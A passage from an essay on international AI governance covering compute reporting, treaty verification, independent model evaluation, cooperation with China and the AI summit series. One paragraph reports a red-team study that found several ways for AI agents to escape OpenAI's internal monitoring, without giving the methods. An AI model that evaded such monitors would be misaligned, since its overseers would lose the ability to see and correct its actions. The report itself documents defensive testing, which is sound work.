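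A bigger gap is that some of the largest developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to their provider, so developer and provider could both gain from a false report. Heim and colleagues suggested whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and limits on such partnerships. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the same weakness in the comparison with banking. Financial rules work through banks, but a company that uses compute on its own premises has no such intermediary.

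### Reporting across borders

A customer could also split its training between countries. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Trager called for an international reporting regime for developers and compute providers, partly to catch this. He acknowledged that customers would worry about confidentiality, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). Providers could report only metadata where possible, and build on the methods they already use to catch unauthorised cryptocurrency mining.

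Metadata about companies raises fewer privacy problems than personal data, but governments may still object to a foreign provider reporting on their firms. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the European Court of Justice had struck down two EU–US data-sharing arrangements, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. They suggested that American providers could report to the government of the customer's own country, which would share some of the information with the US government. This might work between allies, but rivals would have to trust the government with the most reason to conceal something. Trager also accepted that countries might need exceptions for national security, and these could cover the training runs that rivals fear most.

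### Checking a rival state

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, took on this harder case. They asked which agreements states could check, given that each might cheat if it expected to get away with it. Their answers varied a great deal:

| Type of agreement | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
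| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources | Work jointly towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to a computational emergency | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Set rules for AI development and use there | No | Yes |
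| Regulate weapons | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that states can already check resemble older ones on nuclear technology or joint institutions. Regulation is harder to check because the rules apply to computations. A satellite can photograph a data centre and its power supply, but it can't show what the chips are calculating. A state can also prove that it has an ability much more easily than it can prove that it lacks one.

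Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem difficult. They assumed that developers could train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites would need checking too. Google had already trained a Gemini model across several data centres. They also assumed that better algorithms might quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. A scheme that works under all four assumptions should also work in easier conditions. The estimates are more optimistic about politics, however, since the last column of the table depends on states making a serious effort for years.

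States demand more verification when they have more to fear from violations. They took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention because they first had to work out how to check compliance. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. If governments come to see advanced AI as decisive in war, they will probably want at least as much assurance as they had for chemical weapons.

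### Inspectors, satellites or hardware?

Satellites and spies can work without a state's cooperation and can catch it leaving a site out of its declaration, but they cannot follow everything that happens inside a rival's data centres. Human inspectors could start work fairly quickly, but they may be deceived, and they may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Harack and colleagues therefore thought inspectors were too unreliable to support a treaty on their own.

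Chips could report on themselves, but adding new functions to them would take years and might need the help of Nvidia and Huawei. Nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a state could not be sure its rival had added nothing else. Separate hardware, for instance in a data centre's networking equipment, looks more promising. Manufacturers could make it with older techniques while both sides watched, and Harack and colleagues thought a focused effort might deploy it in as little as several months.

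The scheme they describe in most detail combines such hardware with cryptography. For example, two states might agree not to train models on a certain kind of dangerous biological data. They would inspect and then continuously monitor each other's data centres. While one state trains a model, the hardware would produce *cryptographic commitments*, short strings computed from the data and code that don't reveal either. If anyone later altered the data, the strings would no longer match.

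After the training run, the state sends the encrypted data and code to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the material matches the earlier strings, then run tests on it and release only the results. The state doing the checking can also keep its tests secret, so the other state cannot prepare a model to pass them.

Hardware could produce the commitments in two ways. Some leading AI chips already offer *confidential computing*, which lets someone verify the result of a calculation without seeing the data behind it. Alternatively, new network equipment could record commitments for all the traffic passing through it. States might use both, so that a cheater would have to defeat two systems. The network version relies on mature technology, but its cost at full scale is unknown.

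All this covers only the hardware that inspectors know about. Suppose a country has a million recorded chips and can account for what 950,000 of them were doing. A secret project could then have used at most 50,000 of the recorded chips, plus any that the country had made or smuggled in without declaring them. The best gaming chips are also nearly as capable as specialised ones. Including them makes a treaty much harder to run, but exempting them leaves a good deal of AI work unregulated.

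### The price of being checked

Evidence that a state is keeping an agreement may also help a rival attack that state. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the apparatus that protected his regime. Under an AI agreement, an inspector would want to confirm that every chip is where the state declared it to be, but an army that depends on those chips will not want its enemies to know where they are.

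The cryptographic scheme is meant to ease this conflict by revealing only whether a computation followed the rules. For military sites, Harack and colleagues suggested looking into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check and monitor before the army moved them to a secret location. Both ideas need more research. The neutral data centre would also have to protect each side's secrets from the other's best hackers, and no existing facility has done that.

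Their conclusion that states could verify data-centre rules within a few years rests on a review of research and conversations across disciplines. It is an informed engineering judgement that nobody has tested at scale. They also acknowledged that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly limited an important military technology they had no substitute for.

### From a report to a working system

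In *AI Verification* (April 2026), Ben Harack, the report's lead author, described a first practical step, a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack argued that this approach could already be used at scale for commercial models. But industry designed confidential computing for business customers, and Harack would not bet on it withstanding a determined attack by the United States or China. The demonstration therefore supports better audits of companies more than it supports a treaty between great powers.

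Other researchers have worked on the remaining problems. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rivals could quickly add to existing data centres, for instance to check an agreement to slow down. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check limits on research itself. Such limits would matter if better algorithms made caps on compute useless, but research leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements, and one of its sources alone lists up to a hundred policies. The field has many ideas but mostly lacks hardware that someone has built and tested against attacks.

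Some of the pressure to build verification technology now comes from inside the AI industry. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The think tank IFP examined their case and found the risks uncertain but serious enough to prepare for. It recommended that government and industry form a consortium to develop verification technology, with shared hardware for testing, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommended that American officials use their AI talks with China to prepare verification measures.

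In the same list, IFP called for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. These could give Washington more leverage in a negotiation, but they could also push China towards the separate supply chain that Sastry and colleagues warned about, which would make China's chips harder to count.

### Who examines the models?

Even a complete record of a training run would not show everything the finished model can do, so someone has to test it. AI companies hold most of what a tester needs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) finds that these companies largely control what gets assessed, who assesses it, who pays and what the public learns. Researchers who test a model without permission may lose access or face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

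Trager co-wrote two papers on this problem in 2023. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives six requirements for outside scrutiny under the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. He wrote the other, *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, with Benjamin Bucknall. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites their work for the point that the interfaces companies offer are too shallow and inflexible for much important research. An outsider who can only send questions and read answers learns less than one who can examine the model's weights. But deeper access also makes theft and misuse easier, so the difficulty is finding arrangements between these extremes.

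It also matters who writes the tests. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (2025), Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues considered governments, government contractors, independent groups funded by grants, and the companies themselves, and favoured a mix. Companies know their models best but have an interest in passing. Governments can better write tests that draw on secret knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Harack and colleagues advised governments to keep parts of their tests hidden so that developers could not train models to pass them. Independent groups can challenge both companies and governments if they have enough access and money.

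In autumn 2026 two leading companies gave outsiders more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

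These arrangements do well on access, expertise and willingness to look for problems. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape notice, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. Someone who could only question a public chatbot could not have found these gaps.

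Independence is weaker. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement on the point they would most like to check. METR was still free to criticise Anthropic, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

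Proportionality is harder to judge, because how closely a company is examined depends on what it agrees to as well as on the danger. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss the regulator those examiners work for. A country seeking certification could require this kind of access by law and let its regulator pick the examiners.

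## Who should take part in setting international AI rules, and where?

International rules take years to negotiate and leave governments less free to experiment, so Trager and his co-authors have asked which parts of AI policy need them. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) compared nine policy areas using four reasons for states to act together. Harm may cross borders. Companies may move to wherever the rules are weakest (regulatory arbitrage). Some governments lack the staff or equipment to regulate AI themselves. Incompatible national standards (a failure of interoperability) can split markets or weaken safety measures.

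Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international action in five areas: oversight of compute providers, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, and content provenance (ways to show where a picture or text came from). The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation.

Oversight of compute providers illustrates all four reasons. A criminal in one country can use a model trained in a rented data centre in another. If only one government makes its providers report large training runs, a developer can rent chips in a neighbouring country. A small country may host a big data centre but have no officials who can interpret its usage records. And if a developer splits a run between two countries, nobody can calculate the total compute unless both record it in the same way. Biased models cross borders too,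 but a common standard for bias mitigation would probably be harder to write and less useful, because countries disagree about what counts as unfair treatment and many already have their own discrimination laws.

The low ranking of chip distribution seems inconsistent with the certification proposal, which would let members withhold chips from uncertified countries. Chip distribution may rank low because so few countries make advanced chips that they can control exports without a wider agreement.

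The four reasons leave out the costs of international rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of a scientific review that began with the Bletchley summit, repeats the reasons but adds costs such as lost sovereignty and drawn-out negotiations between countries with different values. An area could therefore score well on all four and still be a poor subject for a treaty. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the research partners, recommends national rules or lighter coordination for the lower-ranked areas.

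### Is AI safety a public good?

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) asked how much of AI safety meets this definition. Trager was one of the paper's 16 authors, along with researchers at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities.

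A lower risk of AI disaster fits the definition well because, like a stable climate, it benefits every country, including those that contributed nothing to it. Much of the knowledge from safety research also fits, since a testing method still works after someone else copies it, although patents and secrecy can restrict access for a while. The inputs to that research don't fit, because two labs cannot use the same chip at the same time or spend the same grant, and specialists are scarce.

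Some safety research is hard to classify because it also makes AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues thought developers could separate monitoring tools, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms from capabilities fairly cleanly. Alignment and reliability research is harder to separate, so a state may refuse to share it with a rival even if sharing would make both states safer.

Public goods attract free-riders, and how a good is produced affects who has to help. A breakthrough in proving that a system is safe might need only one well-funded team, which could then share the result with everyone. Common assessment standards need many countries to adopt them, or developers will move to those that don't. Basic monitoring is only as good as it is in the country that does it worst, because one unsafe lab can put everyone at risk. So the argument for including almost every country is strong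 for monitoring and much weaker for technical breakthroughs.

Calling safety a global responsibility could also let the main developers avoid their own responsibility for it. Blomquist and colleagues took this objection seriously, along with the worry that companies would do less safety research if they had to give away the results. Poorer countries also complain that rich ones may use safety rules to slow their development. Climate negotiators answered the same complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Blomquist and colleagues saw the parallel but did not propose a division of duties for AI.

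### Working with China

Britain invited China to the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. They signed a declaration that many risks from AI are international and best addressed through cooperation.

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), a plan for later summits, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, with Trager as senior author, argued for keeping China involved. They considered the major AI powers essential to meaningful progress and included China in their suggested core group. They preferred neutral hosts so that these powers would come. They also warned that China might feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to which it did not belong.

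This follows from Trager's earlier work. Certification is much less effective if a large market stays out, and a promise of restraint among allies does little to address a race with a country outside the alliance.

It is harder to show that an invitation changes what a government does. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva the same month, and in November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Bletchley summit may have helped, but both governments had their own reasons to want that agreement.

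Joint research carries more risk than a joint declaration. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four dangers. Working together might advance harmful capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a rival the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The 22 authors, Trager among them, applied these tests to four kinds of research:

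| Area | Main dangers | Ways to limit them |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Exposing details of chips or data-centre security; hidden backdoors | Develop the tools in the open and pay people to find flaws |
| Protocols and best practices | A state or company steers the standard to its own advantage | Write down knowledge that both sides already have, and avoid military topics |
| Shared infrastructure | A partner uses the computing power for harmful systems or tampers with it | Share testing software instead of computing power |
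| Evaluations | Revealing how to draw out dangerous abilities, or secrets about cyber defences | Test for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers |

They concluded that verification and protocols were easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but did not rule out the last two. Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from preventing accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. American and Chinese academics already work together a great deal. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers.

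Bucknall and colleagues examined the risks of cooperation and left its benefits for later research, so their ranking reflects only risk. Protocols are safe to share partly because they record what everyone already knows, so agreeing on them may achieve little. Verification seems a better area for cooperation, because a government is more likely to trust equipment that it helped to design, and the treaties that Harack and colleagues studied would depend on that trust.

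The ranking also complicates the findings of Dennis and colleagues. Incident monitoring and risk management scored well in both papers, so rivals have a strong reason to cooperate on them and can do so fairly safely. Model evaluations scored highly as a subject for international action but are among the riskier things to work on with a rival, so allies may have to do most of that work among themselves.

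### Voice and access

Most countries are neither leading AI developers nor close allies of one. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) calls their people the "Global AI Majority", who live mainly in Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and parts of Eastern Europe. These regions have less computing power and fewer specialists, and developers train models largely on English-language data.

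Voice is influence over how the world governs AI, and access is the ability to use or build it. A country can have one without the other. Its diplomats might help write a standard for models that its universities cannot afford to run, or its hospitals might depend on a foreign model that its owner can withdraw without consulting them. At the Delhi summit in 2026, the United States offered technical assistance through a "Tech Corps" and a scheme to connect foreign companies to American AI systems, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Such offers could widen access a good deal, but they give the recipients no say over the rules.

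Leading states have a reason to limit access to AI, because the same model can be used in a hospital and a weapons programme. Adan and colleagues proposed aligning these states' interests with those of other countries, designing institutions so that more countries can take part, and providing assurance that wider access will be safe. They compared options ranging from countries building their own models to "structured access", in which people use a deployed model under controls. Structured access is cheaper and easier to police, but it leaves a country dependent on the supplier. For the near term they recommended better internet connections, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies, though only the regional bodies would directly give a country more say in international rules.

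All this costs money. *Financing the AI Triad* (February 2026), part of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's work on its *International AI Governance* theme, sets out a framework for building local AI ecosystems from compute, data and algorithms. It makes sense to treat the three together, because a new data centre won't produce a good Swahili model without enough Swahili text and people who know how to train on it.

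### The case for a smaller club

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to start with a coalition of democracies. According to the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, member countries would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict what adversaries can get. Universal participation would come later.

There are good reasons to set AI rules in small groups of like-minded states. Such groups usually agree faster, as Velasco and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 plan. Allies can share dangerous test results they would never show a rival. They also don't have to wait for verification technology that nobody has yet deployed at scale, because they already have other reasons to trust one another.

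The Toda Peace Institute's critic replied that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but mostly leaves out the institutions of the nuclear age. The United States negotiated many of these with the Soviet Union, its main adversary. Trager's race models suggest a further problem, because in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a hostile laggard gives up if its technology is feeble but gambles if it has a decent chance of winning. Restricting chips might therefore make the race safer if China ended up hopelessly behind, but more dangerous if it were only slightly behind. With Chinese open models only months behind the best closed ones, the second outcome looks more likely for now.

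A club of allies may also share less freely than the argument assumes. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* recounts how an American order in June 2026 barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's models. The order came just before the G7 met at Évian, where the leaders of some of America's closest allies, having learned that Washington could cut them off, discussed who could be trusted with the technology.

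Like Amodei's coalition of democracies, Trager's certification scheme could begin with a few major players, but the two differ in how other countries could join. A country with any political system could join Trager's scheme by meeting its standards on civilian AI, which gives a rival some reason to adopt them. China could join the coalition only if it changed its system of government or the members changed their minds about admitting it.

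### A plan for the summits

Rivals, allies and smaller states might all be able to meet at the AI summits. The Bletchley and Seoul summits each brought together the same 28 invited participants at ministerial level, while a smaller group of leaders met separately. Velasco and colleagues credited the two summits with the first international declaration on advanced AI safety, commitments from companies, and a regular schedule of meetings that held people to their promises. At Seoul, for instance, companies agreed to present their risk management frameworks at the Paris summit.

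France expected more than 90 countries at the Paris summit in February 2025 and added subjects such as culture and the future of work. A wider agenda attracts more countries, but Velasco and colleagues feared it would draw the summits into broader arguments, such as those about social media. They wanted the summits to keep focusing on the most capable systems because no other forum did.

Their summit plan drew on a workshop that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with organisers of the earlier summits. Bringing such people together is a large part of the Initiative's work, and it also convened the experts behind the recommendations on the UK frontier AI bill. Thirty people wrote the summit plan, including researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Institute for International Studies and two people at Google DeepMind. The document notes that they do not necessarily agree with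 every recommendation. It shows that specialists from rival countries can work on a common plan, but not that their governments would accept it.

Trager and many of the same people reviewed progress after the Paris and Delhi summits. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a follow-up subtitled *One Year Later*, found more enthusiasm for the summits than for reforming them:

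| | Plan of February 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | One track on advanced AI for leading countries and companies; a second, wider track on public benefits | Not adopted; recommended again |
| Secretariat | A small team that stays on from one summit to the next | Still ad hoc; a more durable one recommended |
| Agenda | Core members set a multi-year plan for the first track; the host sets the second | Hosts still decide; coordination recommended again |
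| Hosts | Countries bid, with rotation between regions, two years ahead | Hosts announced through 2028 |
| Meetings | A summit every year, with technical and ministerial meetings between | Summits in 2025 and 2026; technical meetings recommended again |

The early announcement of hosts is the closest match, though it doesn't show that governments copied the bidding system. The authors mainly changed their emphasis. In 2025 they worried that too much structure would discourage hosts, because the freedom to shape a summit had helped win the backing of national leaders. By 2026 they thought the summits needed "institutional maturity", because larger meetings could crowd out sustained work on frontier AI.

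Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* supports part of that diagnosis, noting that the New Delhi declaration has no mechanism for tracking whether anyone keeps its voluntary commitments. A permanent team could do that. But the article also describes Delhi, the first summit in a Global Majority country, as a shift towards the needs of countries that earlier summits neglected. People in those countries may see the change as long overdue, even if it looks like a loss of focus to researchers in Oxford.

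The two-track plan would give most countries access to the meetings but little voice in running them, which is close to the problem that Trager and Adan had described a few months earlier. Its suggested core group has 16 members, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but none from Africa or Latin America. Only core members could bid to host a summit, and they would choose the hosts, so rotating between regions would never bring a summit to either region unless the membership changed. Core members would also run the steering committee, which could propose countries for the second track. A small group probably is better at negotiating limits on frontier AI, and Velasco and colleagues wanted periodic reviews of who qualifies.

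### The United Nations and the scientists

The 2025 plan left universal participation mainly to the United Nations. The summits would be a faster complement, sharing information and coordinating their calendar with the UN. The UN now has its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the difficulty in its title. China supports multilateral governance and has announced its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, although, according to IAPS, its delegation in Delhi did not mention the organization. With more forums to choose from, each power can favour the one that suits it.

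Scientific assessment may be easier to share than rule-making. Trager and his co-authors suggested a Commission on Frontier AI in 2023, modelled on the climate panel, and the Initiative returned to the subject in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (August 2024). Bucknall and colleagues later counted joint reviews of the evidence among the safer forms of cooperation between rivals. Such reviews mostly use published research, so they reveal few secrets, and they can give negotiators a common set of facts. However, governments may bend the findings to suit their interests.

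Two international bodies now report on the science of AI. The International AI Safety Report concentrates on the safety of general-purpose AI. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in its interim version in May 2024, along with the EU and the UN, and a new edition appeared in February 2026. The UN's advisory body on AI recommended a separate scientific panel that would report every year on opportunities as well as risks, and the General Assembly voted to create one in August 2025. This division resembles the two tracks of the summit plan, with a narrow body focused on frontier AI and a broader one that more governments will regard as their own. The two could still duplicate each other's work, or reach different findings that governments could choose between.

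### What AI safety institutes can do

Governments also need staff who can test models. AI safety institutes grew out of the Bletchley summit, and by early 2025 their international network linked nine countries and the EU, with Kenya the only African member. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, and the network ran a pilot exercise using testing software from Britain and Singapore. Allies can do this kind of evaluation together more easily than rivals can.

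*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) sets out three ways for AI safety institutes to help write standards: among the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, between those countries and China, or with the whole world. All three could run at the same time, with the institutes keeping them consistent. This would let participation vary by subject, so a standard for reporting incidents could include every country while a test for biological weapons knowledge stayed among a few.

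In his work on the UK bill, Trager proposed a mainly scientific role for the British institute. Caputo and colleagues wanted it to be an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. They left open whether a new regulator or existing ones should enforce the law. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access may find it hard to also punish them.

The AI safety institutes have changed since Trager's group wrote about them. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute has moved closer to verification through its demonstration with OpenMined and Anthropic. The value of the institutes' network for international rules depends on whether members accept one another's test results and whether they can work with China without having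 to share their most sensitive tests.
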